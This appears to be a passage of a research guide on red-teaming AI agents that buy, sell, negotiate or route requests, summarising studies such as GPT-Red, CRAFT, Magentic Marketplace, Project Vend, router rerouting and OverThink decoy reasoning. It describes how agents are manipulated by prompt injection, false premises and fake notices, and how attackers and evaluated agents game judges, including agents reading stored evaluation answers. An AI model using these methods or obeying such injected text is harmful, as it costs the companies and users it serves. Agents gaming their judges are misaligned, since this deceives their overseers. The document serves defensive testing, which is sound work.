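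GPT-Red followed in July 2026. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. According to Wallace and colleagues, the training system first picks a task, a defender, a goal and a place for the attack, such as a search result. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender and submits one. If the attack breaks the limits on what GPT-Red may change, it scores zero. Otherwise, the system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its work. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Without the task requirement, the defender could win by refusing to do anything.

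OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the model attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first worked on a simulated copy of the agent whose tool calls it could see, then used its attack on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The price minimum didn't stop the attack because both prices met it.

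GPT-Red has limits as a template for testing before UAT. OpenAI keeps it for internal use, and its training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. That training covered prompt injections and jailbreaks, which don't include a false delivery date. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but the company had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks. The figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a dishonest quote or an attacker that uses different methods.

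More organisations can use smaller attackers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The trained attackers succeeded more often than the original model, even on kinds of goals they weren't trained on. However, the original model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the best of the trained attackers, so a company that wants broad coverage still has to ask for it separately.

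### Three systems and their limits

The red-teaming agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built at the security company Dreadnode takes instructions in plain English. It chooses from more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 "transforms", which translate a request, encode it or frame it as role-play. It then writes and runs the test program, scores the responses and drafts a report. In a test on Llama 4 Scout, a chat model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful content and bias, the agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours.

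The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, but its results list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. It doesn't explain the gap, but the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that Llama refused. The system recorded 573 "findings", which is 85% of the 674 attacks, and rated 152 of them low severity. The remaining 421 equal the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined.

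The same model, Kimi K2, wrote and judged the attacks, so any blind spot it had would affect both jobs. The paper also acknowledges that the agent's choice of strategies wasn't formally compared with an expert's. The catalogue includes attacks on tools, but Llama had no tools to misuse in this trial. The trial shows that an agent can organise a large jailbreak test quickly, but not that it can find the weak point in a spending rule.

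Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, put an attacker agent and an evaluator agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with the target agent. Their case study was NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. The testers inserted attacks directly into the search results, so they didn't have to wait for the assistant to find a poisoned document. This method shows what happens once hostile text reaches the assistant, but not how easily a real attacker could get it into the search results.

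People wrote the first attacks for each of 22 scenarios, and Lakera's attacker agent produced variants. The team ran 21 attacks per scenario five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs, and scored each run at three stages of the report. For attacks in search results, the average risk score fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. For attacks in the user's own request, it went from 0.42 to 0.44. Scoring only the final report would not have shown that the risk from search-result attacks fell after the first summary.

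At least one attack fully succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including the one most similar to a dishonest quote, in which the attack aimed to put false figures into a financial report. But the assistant had only search tools and followed a fixed sequence of steps. The study didn't cover tool misuse or attacks spread over a conversation, both of which matter for an agent that negotiates and places orders.

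PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teaming, gives testers parts to assemble: sets of attack prompts, programs that run conversations, scorers and a record of every exchange. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found it strong at automated conversations, scoring and logging, but also found that it "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". PyRIT can score what an agent says about using a tool but can't detect whether the agent used it.

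Suppose the purchasing agent replies that its order is awaiting approval when it has already placed two smaller orders. PyRIT's standard scorers would evaluate only the reply. A tester can fix this by connecting PyRIT to the test ordering system and writing a scorer that reads the order records, but that takes engineering work. The Cloud Security Alliance also stresses that PyRIT depends on an expert to set the strategy and interpret the results.

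### Judging the result

The most dependable way to judge an agent's action is with a program that compares records before and after the attack. For the purchasing agent, the program can check the orders table for the supplier, quantity and price, and the tool log for whether the agent opened all three quotes. Smooth wording in the agent's reply doesn't affect the result, but the program can still miss a failure nobody defined, such as the agent increasing an order after it passes the approval check.

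Model judges handle questions that are hard to write as code, such as whether the agent indirectly gave a supplier confidential information. Ghosh and colleagues gave their judge separate instructions for each scenario and allowed only three scores: 0, 0.5 and 1. On 99 outputs, the judge's score matched the human label exactly in 76.8% of cases, was higher in 9.1% and was lower in 14.1%. The average score was 0.27 for the judge and 0.30 for people. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, close averages don't show that the judge is reliable on a single finding, which may hold up a release.

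A judge's errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a red-team agent makes 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. The developers then fix the weakness completely, and the red-team agent tries again:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 0 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 18 | 0 |
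| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 49 | 50 |
| True success rate | 2.0% | 0% |
| Measured success rate | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The fix worked perfectly, but the measured rate fell by only about a quarter because only 18 of the 67 successes recorded before the fix (27%) were real. Srivastava and colleagues recommend treating the judge as a classifier and reporting measures such as precision (the share of recorded successes that are real) and recall (another name for the TPR).

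If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the measured rate given earlier can be turned round to estimate the true rate α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct figure. In practice, the error rates come from a human-labelled sample, and when the true rate is 2%, a small error in the FPR can shift the result by more than the rate itself.

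Human review of the 67 recorded successes would remove the 49 false ones, but it wouldn't find the two real successes that the judge missed among the 933 recorded failures. Reviewers therefore also need to check a sample of failures, and they are more likely to find missed successes if they choose failures with unusual tool calls or high costs. Dheekonda and colleagues' system lets reviewers reclassify a result and automatically recalculates all the totals, so the headline rate at least reflects their corrections.

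The judge's errors also affect the search. A false negative can make the red-team agent abandon an attack that works. A false positive ends the search early and puts a useless attack in the store. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, a session of 25 attempts has a 72% chance of at least one false success even when the target is perfectly secure.

Training makes this worse, because the attacker learns which mistakes the judge makes. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation without accomplishing the intended task. Suppose the judge checks only whether the purchasing agent claims in its final message to have chosen the £11.20 supplier. An attacker could learn to make the agent claim this while it orders at £9.10. The attacker's score would rise throughout training,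 and the company would end up with a large collection of attacks that never make the agent overpay.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, though the program was improving an agent's prompt rather than attacking the agent. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose although the passage added nothing. In early runs without a sandbox, the agents being evaluated could also reach stored results from earlier evaluations, and some read the answers. A red-team agent with access to the judge's files could do the same.

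The choice of reward seems to affect both the amount of reward hacking and the complexity of the attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found little reward hacking when a model judged each goal against detailed criteria specific to that goal. In the researchers' earlier experiments, attackers rewarded for satisfying a single automatic detector on a single goal usually produced simpler attacks, with more reward hacking.

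Testers can also use one judge for training and another for the final results. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this, checked the scores against human judgments and found substantial agreement. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the scorer separate from the attacker, so that a tester can replace a model judge with a fixed rule where the target allows it, as an agent that spends money often does. If the attacker earns its reward only when the wrong order appears in the ordering system, it has to cause the wrong order. Scoring the attacker by its profit works similarly.

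The second judge needs its own test on cases that weren't used to adjust it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted their judge on a sample of 15 cases until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 software repositories, the same judge agreed with people 51.9% of the time.

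## What tests of buying, selling and customer-service agents have found

When an attack's result can be measured in money, a tester can sometimes score it without a judge. In a March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues used the profit-seeking attacker described earlier. After each game, they told it only how much it had earned. The study comes close to a red-team test of cost rules because the attacker learns to take money from the target by whatever means work.

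### An attacker that learns from its profit

The attacker is GPT-5.2, prompted with a bargaining strategy. A search program writes three variants of each prompt in its pool and tests each variant in several games against the target, which stays the same throughout. The program keeps the four variants with the highest average profit and repeats the process for five rounds. This is the TAP method described earlier, with profit in place of a judge's score. During a game, the attacker sees the target's messages but not its private costs, and it can change only its own messages and offers.

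Wang and colleagues tested six target models in four games of up to ten turns. One is the game described earlier, in which two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30. In the trade game, a buyer rents a computer chip that is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to provide. In the project game, two players each value a shared project at 70 and must put up 100 between them. In the auction, two bidders both value an item at 30, and the higher sealed bid wins. For each target, the researchers ran 20 games with the attacker's original prompt and 20 with the best prompt the search had found. The ranges below cover the averages for the six targets:

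| Game | Attacker's average profit before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 |
| Trade | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 |
| Shared project | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 |
| Auction | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 |

In the first three games, a deal creates at most 40 for the two sides to share, so any attacker profit above 40 means the target took a loss it could have avoided by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did worst in all three. In the project game, it paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it. In the trade game, it rented out the chip for an average of about 20, half of what the chip cost it.

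The attacker's profit can be a misleading guide to the target's losses. In the division game, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1 per game and Kimi-K2 lost only 2.4, yet the attacker's average profit was lowest against GPT-5.2, at 39.1, compared with 42.4 against Kimi-K2. The two players' results add up to 40 whenever they reach a deal, so GPT-5.2 must have made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 in each. The attacker averaged less against it only because the other seven games ended without a deal. A company testing its own agent should therefore measure the agent's losses rather than the attacker's profit.

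Wang and colleagues report that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency, invented procedures and plausible constraints. For example, it claimed that a display error had swapped the two players' shares, or that it had a fixed budget. It also used prompt injection. The researchers sorted the attacker's messages into 21 groups, and in six of them the sample message tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions or pricing rules. An injection filter might catch those messages, but a false claim about a display error has no obvious feature for it to detect.

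The researchers then used the successful attacks to build a defence. They selected the games in which the target had done worst, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the start of its prompt. In the division game, all six targets went from an average loss to an average gain of between 1.6 and 9.3. This is still far below the 20 that an even split would give, and the average doesn't show whether the targets were accepting poor deals or refusing most deals.

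Wang and colleagues tested the new rules against the same attacker that had produced them. They say that in preliminary tests most of the hardened targets also held up against newly optimised attackers, though some needed further hardening. The tests included no honest counterparties, so the study doesn't establish whether a hardened agent would still close a fair deal with a supplier who is in a hurry. The games are also much simpler than a purchase, since the targets had no records to check and no manager to ask.

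Another possible defence is to train the model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small open model trained to bargain as a buyer scored 0.695 (higher is better) against a seller who begged for a higher price and 0.499 against one who used insults and threats. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, scored 0.380 and 0.126 on the same measure. This suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how well a model bargains under pressure. The scores compare two buyers, so they don't show how much the sellers' tactics lowered either buyer's score.

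### False claims, hidden instructions and quick replies

A dishonest supplier may not be able to practise against its victim. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what such a business could achieve by changing only its own description, which it wrote before any customer arrived. In the simulated market, customers' agents search for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Each customer's agent has instructions to find a business that meets all the requirements at the lowest price.

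The researchers wrote five kinds of dishonest description by hand: fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, a plain injected instruction to choose this business, and a stronger injection presented as an emergency warning about the competition. They compared each with an honest description by counting how many of three possible payments the business received.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made fewer than one payment on average, although Gemini's average rose to 1.6 when the restaurant used the emergency warning. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the businesses that used injections. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented reviews.

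The attacks used fixed descriptions, so good results show that an agent resists those descriptions, but not that it would resist a supplier who keeps rewriting them. The measure counts payments to the dishonest restaurant even when its food is as cheap as anyone else's, so it doesn't show whether customers overpaid.

Bansal and colleagues also found that customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business sent the first proposal, a weakness that businesses can exploit without making false claims. Depending on the model and the market, the agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted all the manipulative descriptions, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time.

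A supplier could exploit this bias by replying quickly with a high price. If the purchasing agent must compare three quotes, taking the first one also skips a required step. The study reports only how often the agents chose each proposal, which isn't enough to calculate how much more they paid. A tester can measure that extra cost by sending the same three quotes in every possible order and checking whether the chosen supplier changes.

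The order of search results mattered less to most models. When choosing among three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The number of results mattered more. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might be able to exploit this by adding many near-duplicate listings to a catalogue, though the researchers didn't test that.

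Agents also get poor deals when nobody is exploiting them. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which scores agents on the deal they get and the care they take in reaching it, finds that leading models usually complete marketplace negotiations but often get less for the user than they could have. A test that counts every poor deal as a successful attack would therefore exaggerate the attacker's effect.

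### Do human testers miss attacks that would not fool a human?

In May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues followed up the marketplace study with *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, in which they looked for attacks that human testers might not think of. They gave a language model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from negotiation to Soviet history, and had it turn each into roughly 12 bargaining strategies, for a total of about 30,000. In one strategy, the buyer treats the goods as hostages and the price as a ransom. In another, the buyer claims that the mathematics of its payment software prevents it from paying more.

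The test was a sale of coffee beans between one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. They had five turns, and the buyer could change only its messages and offers. The researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean.

When GPT-5 played both buyer and seller with no special strategy, there were no losses in 1,000 rounds. When the GPT-5 buyer used the generated strategies, the GPT-5 seller made a loss in 0.5% of rounds, a Gemini 2.5 Flash seller in 0.2% and a Qwen3-4B seller in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues say the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models", which is hard to reconcile with the loss rates of 0.5% for GPT-5 and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

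These low rates may understate the danger, because they are averages over a huge number of mostly useless strategies, and a dishonest buyer would reuse the few that worked. The researchers don't report how often a successful strategy works when it is reused. Wang and colleagues' search selected the best attackers and repeated them, which may help explain why their targets lost money much more often, though the games and most of the models were also different.

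Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers the kinds of manipulation that work on people and that human testers look for attacks they can imagine, so both would miss a strategy that a human seller would find absurd. The results support part of this. A GPT-5 buyer without a strategy caused no losses in 1,000 rounds. If its true loss rate were also 0.5%, the chance of that result would be less than 1%, so the strategies probably made a difference. Huang and colleagues give no baseline for the other two sellers, and Qwen3-4B might sell below cost even to a buyer without a strategy.

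But the data don't show that the strategies caused losses because they were strange, or that human testers would have missed them. The study had no human testers, and it gives no loss rates for familiar tactics such as a low opening offer or an appeal to authority, although the researchers say the sellers resisted these. Some strategies are also hard to classify as familiar or strange. One successful buyer cited an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee, which is an appeal to authority, though an odd one. Wang and colleagues' attacker found the fixed-budget claim without using Wikipedia.

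Some evidence also suggests that people do think of attacks that would only work on a machine. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined the prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan (2026), the competition showed that prompt injection can be highly effective between AI negotiators. Huang and colleagues themselves cite journalists who used absurd stories to get free goods from an AI shopkeeper.

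A fair test of the hypothesis would give human testers and the strategy generator the same number of attempts against the same sellers, then show the successful messages to human sellers. It would also need ordinary tactics for comparison, which could come from real haggling. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) collected transcripts of haggling in shops and markets, with tactics such as pretending to walk away, and used a language model to write 50 hostile buyer profiles based on them. For now, the follow-up is a good reason to add machine-generated strategies to a test, but not a reason to think that human testers can't find them.

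### Talking a service agent out of its policy

Customer-service agents usually have less room to bargain than shopkeepers, because they follow a written policy on who can get a refund or change a booking. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM built CRAFT, a red-team system for getting such agents to break their policies (*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, 2025). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, all now old models.

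CRAFT divides the attack between four models. One identifies the parts of the policy that block the request. Another invents a false premise under which the policy would allow it, and a third lists the facts that the attacker mustn't mention. The fourth talks to the agent for up to 30 turns. To get a ticket cancelled against the policy, for example, the attacker might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that the fare was basic economy. The attacker can read the whole policy but can change only its own messages.

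The tasks come from an existing benchmark of simulated airline and retail customers. To find the airline requests that policy forbids, the researchers ran an agent without the policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand. This left 20 of the 50 airline tasks. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the specific forbidden action, not if it merely gets confused. The researchers ran each task four times.

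With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of airline runs. A simulated customer who asked for the same forbidden things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. Asking was therefore enough to cause most of the failures CRAFT found, and planning added 27.5 percentage points. Emotional pressure worked in 50% of runs. A well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without rules worked in 35%, less often than asking without a strategy.

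The researchers also removed parts of CRAFT to see which ones mattered. The success rate fell to about 47% without the model that invents a premise and to 55% without the one that reads the policy. Removing the list of things to avoid lowered it only to 67.5%, which is two fewer successes in 80 runs. Nakash and colleagues consider such avoidance important, but the experiment gives little support for that. A company setting up its own red-team agent should probably start by giving it the policy and time to plan.

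The paper also reports the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a task has c successes in n runs, the chance that k randomly chosen runs include at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in four runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 100%. For GPT-4o in the airline tasks, pass@1 was 70% and pass@4 was 85%. A dishonest customer can usually start a new chat, so the higher figure may be closer to the company's real exposure.

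In the retail tasks, the agent had to verify a secret code before changing an order. The verification tool always reported a failure, so any change to an order was a violation. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 2.5% of runs, and at least once in four runs on 6.7% of tasks. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 31.7% and 46.7%. This clear, simple rule was easier to follow than the airline policy, but an ordering tool that refused all changes until verification succeeded would have stopped all of these attacks.

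Nakash and colleagues tried three defences, all of which changed only the prompt. One told the agent that the policy takes priority over the user, one repeated the whole policy before every reply, and one repeated only the parts relevant to the request. Repeating the relevant parts worked best. On average across the five target models, it reduced CRAFT's success rate from 67.5% to 51.5% on a single attempt and from 85% to 76% within four attempts. The effect varied widely between models. It roughly halved the single-attempt rate for GPT-4o, from 70% to 36.2%, but didn't help DeepSeek-V3 at all.

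The researchers removed all the legitimate requests from the benchmark, so an agent that refused everybody would have had a perfect score. This makes the defences hard to recommend. They also didn't let the attacker learn from one run to the next, so the success rates may understate what a persistent customer could do.

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (August 2026) describes a test of a more complete system, a travel assistant the consultancy built for fictional holidays in Cornwall. A filter checked that each request was about travel, and a supervising model then passed tasks to tools that could search for hotels and write to a booking database. The security company DeepKeep attacked the assistant with an automated agent and had human researchers handle the harder conversations. The agent and the researchers both worked through the public interface, without access to the code.

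In one of the nine findings, the attacker combined a fake system instruction with a story of personal hardship, and the assistant confirmed that it had added a free night to a booking. Milliman doesn't say whether the booking record changed, so the assistant may have made a false statement rather than taken an unauthorised action. A false statement can still cost a company money. Milliman notes that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a fare that its chatbot had invented. In other findings, the assistant changed the database on request, inserting fake records and adding a column to the hotels table.

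Milliman also demonstrated an attack very similar to the false delivery claim in the purchasing example. A hotel owner added a fake official notice to the hotel's database entry, saying that the other hotels in town had lost their licences. When a different user asked which hotels were available, the assistant offered only that one. It was the lowest rated hotel but also the cheapest, so a test that checked only whether the user overpaid would have missed the attack.

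The paper doesn't name the underlying model or say how many attacks DeepKeep tried, so the nine findings prove that weaknesses existed but not how hard they were to reach. It also doesn't separate the automated agent's findings from those of the human researchers.

### A real shop with mischievous customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

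In the first phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without researching them. Selling the cubes at a loss was mostly poor shopkeeping, although customers' enthusiasm for them encouraged it. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

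Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had upgraded the model to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and given Claudius better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. It had also instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A human still had to approve purchases. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

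Anthropic had also added a second agent to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, so counting only discounts would have overstated its success. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

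Staff continued to find ways to exploit Claudius. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee had won the job. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic then invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to attack the shop. According to Huang and colleagues, the reporters obtained free snacks by claiming to need them for a company event, used forged documents, and persuaded the agent that a PlayStation was for marketing.

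The project shows that people with no special tools can talk an agent into real losses, and that they will try things a test plan might not include. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so the project can't show which change helped. Anthropic also says that staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so a fall in successful attacks may partly reflect their loss of interest. It gives no count of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

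### Manipulation, bypass and the price of defences

Most of these findings are cases of manipulation. The trade game, the fake credentials, the hotel notice and the claim that a PlayStation was for marketing gave the agent false information or a false sense of urgency, and it then made a bad decision that its rules allowed. The clearest bypass was in the retail tasks, where the agent changed an order without the required verification. The free hotel night was also a bypass if the assistant really added it, because nobody had authorised it. Accepting the first proposal is a bypass only if the policy requires the agent to compare proposals.

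In the airline attacks, an agent may have followed its procedure by looking for proof of insurance and been deceived by a forged certificate, or it may have skipped the check and taken the customer's word. Nakash and colleagues' measure counts both as successful attacks, so a company would have to read the tool log to know which had happened. In Project Vend, the chief executive agent's approval step did run, hundreds of times, but it usually gave the wrong answer. Adding another approval by the same model would be unlikely to fix that.

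The studies measured the benefits of their defences much more carefully than the costs:

| Defence | Effect on attacks or losses | Cost to honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules distilled from attacks, in the division game | Average results rose from losses of 2.4 to 25.0 to gains of 1.6 to 9.3 | Not measured |
| Reminder of relevant policy, for the airline agents | Single-attempt success fell from 67.5% to 51.5% | Not measured |
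| Firewall on user messages, for the travel assistant | Blocked 94% of attacks | Blocked 4% of legitimate requests |
| Price and delivery checks, in the office shop | Not measured separately | Higher prices and longer waits, without figures |
| Manager agent, in the office shop | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled | Not measured |

Only the firewall has a figure in both columns, and DeepKeep both made the firewall and ran the attacks. Milliman had set a limit of 10% for wrongly blocked requests, so 4% counted as a pass. That rate may still be too high for a busy service. If 20 of 10,000 requests are attacks, the firewall would stop about 19 of them and wrongly block about 400 legitimate requests. It also checked only what users typed, so it would not have checked the fake notice in the hotel database.

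## Attacks that raise the cost of running the agent

The purchasing agent can order from the right supplier at £9.10 a unit and still cost the company too much, because the company also pays for the work the agent does to reach its decision. An attacker can increase that work without changing the order.

*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, describes the risk in applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being the work a model does to produce a response. This can lead to denial of service, financial loss, theft of the model and slower service for other users. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* also mentions "denial of wallet", an attack that aims to run up the victim's bill.

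### How the bill builds up

An agent calls its model at every step. Input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, usually have different prices, and some tools charge a fee as well. The running cost of a task is therefore

task cost = sum over all model calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool fees

The prices depend on which model handles the call. Output includes the reasoning tokens that a reasoning model writes before its answer, even if the provider hides them. A retry is another call, so the company pays for the failed attempt too.

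Extra steps cost more than their number suggests, because each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If the first call contains s input tokens and each step adds a more, then n calls contain

total input = n × s + a × n(n − 1) / 2

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and quotes. Each step adds 200 tokens, half of them written by the model. The model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and each tool call costs one cent. In the attacked task, the agent places the same order but then keeps checking whether the stock records are up to date. These figures are invented:

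| | Normal task | Attacked task |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 40 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 39 |
| Input tokens | 42,000 | 476,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 4,000 |
| Input cost | $0.084 | $0.952 |
| Output cost | $0.005 | $0.040 |
| Tool fees | $0.040 | $0.390 |
| Total | $0.129 | $1.382 |

The agent makes eight times as many model calls, but the bill is almost 11 times as high. Some providers discount repeated input, which would narrow the gap. The excess cost of the order is zero in both cases.

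### Pushing a router towards the expensive model

A model router usually scores each request for difficulty. Requests that score at or above a threshold go to the expensive model, and the rest go to the cheap one. The operator chooses the threshold by scoring a sample of typical requests and deciding what share of them should go to the expensive model.

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers of this kind, each set to send about half of its requests to the expensive model. They looked for a short string that would raise the score of any request it preceded. Their program began with a meaningless string. It then picked a token at random, tried 32 replacements for it and kept the highest-scoring version, repeating these steps up to 100 times. The resulting strings looked like gibberish. Simply telling the router to treat a request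 as complex didn't work well.

When the attacker could see the router's scores, the strings moved between 73% and 100% of the cheap model's requests to the expensive one, depending on the router and the type of question. When the attacker had to develop the string on a different router, the success rate varied much more, ranging from 16% to 82% on multiple-choice questions.

The answers were mostly as good as before the attack, and better on school maths problems. With one router, accuracy on these problems rose from 46% to 64% because the expensive model was better at maths, so testing the answers alone would have made the attack look like an improvement.

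Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 of these strings on commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, the total bill rose from $0.13 to about $0.22. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the bill from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect. NotDiamond was harder to influence, but it already sent 82% of the questions to the expensive model, so the attack could add less to the bill. The tests date from late 2024, and these services may have changed since.

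The possible damage from rerouting has a ceiling. Let f be the share of honest requests that go to the expensive model, and let r be its price as a multiple of the cheap model's. If both models use about the same number of tokens, the bill can rise by at most

maximum increase = r / (f × r + 1 − f)

If the expensive model costs 12 times as much as the cheap one (r = 12), an attack can raise the bill to 1.8 times its normal level when half of the honest requests already go to the expensive model, and to 8.3 times when only 4% do. The attack can at most cancel the router's savings, so the more a company's router saves, the more carefully the company should test it.

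The experiments used single questions, not agents working through a purchase. If the purchasing agent's router scores the whole prompt, including the quotes, a supplier could influence the router by putting such a string in its quote. A supplier has no direct way to influence a router that scores only the employee's request.

Attackers can also get requests sent to a cheaper, weaker model. A dishonest supplier might do this if that model is more likely to accept a false delivery claim. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that raise costs from those that use a weaker model to lower the quality of answers or get round safety training. In its tests of the same four routers, one failed in almost every cost attack.

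In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a filter that looks for unnatural text caught 97% of the requests altered with gibberish and wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones. When they had the program search for strings that looked more natural, the same filter caught none. A language model could check or paraphrase each request instead, but the extra model call would use up some of the router's savings.

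Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector that compares each new request with several honest ones and takes a vote. They report that it caught all existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of honest requests on average. This is a good result against known attacks, but the unnatural-text filter also did well until the attacker adapted to it, so a red-team agent should be allowed to revise its attacks against the detector.

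*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that if a router learns from its own past decisions, an attacker could also submit requests designed to bias its next round of training. A test before UAT can't find a fault that appears only once the router has been retrained, so the company would have to repeat the router tests after each retraining.

### Making the model think for longer

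*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) described an attack that makes a model do unnecessary reasoning. The attacker inserted a decoy problem into a document the model would read, along with a reason to solve it and instructions to leave the solution out of the answer. The user got a normal reply, while the operator paid for thousands of extra reasoning tokens.

Some easier problems made better decoys than harder ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps give a model more chances to find a mistake and backtrack.

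In the most extreme result, OpenAI's o1 model went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and still answered every question correctly. The multiple is so large partly because the questions were easy. On harder questions about current facts, token use rose 13-fold to a similar total of 7,150. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, an extra 7,000 tokens cost seven cents with GPT-5 ($10 per million) and $1.89 with GPT-5.5 Pro ($270 per million).

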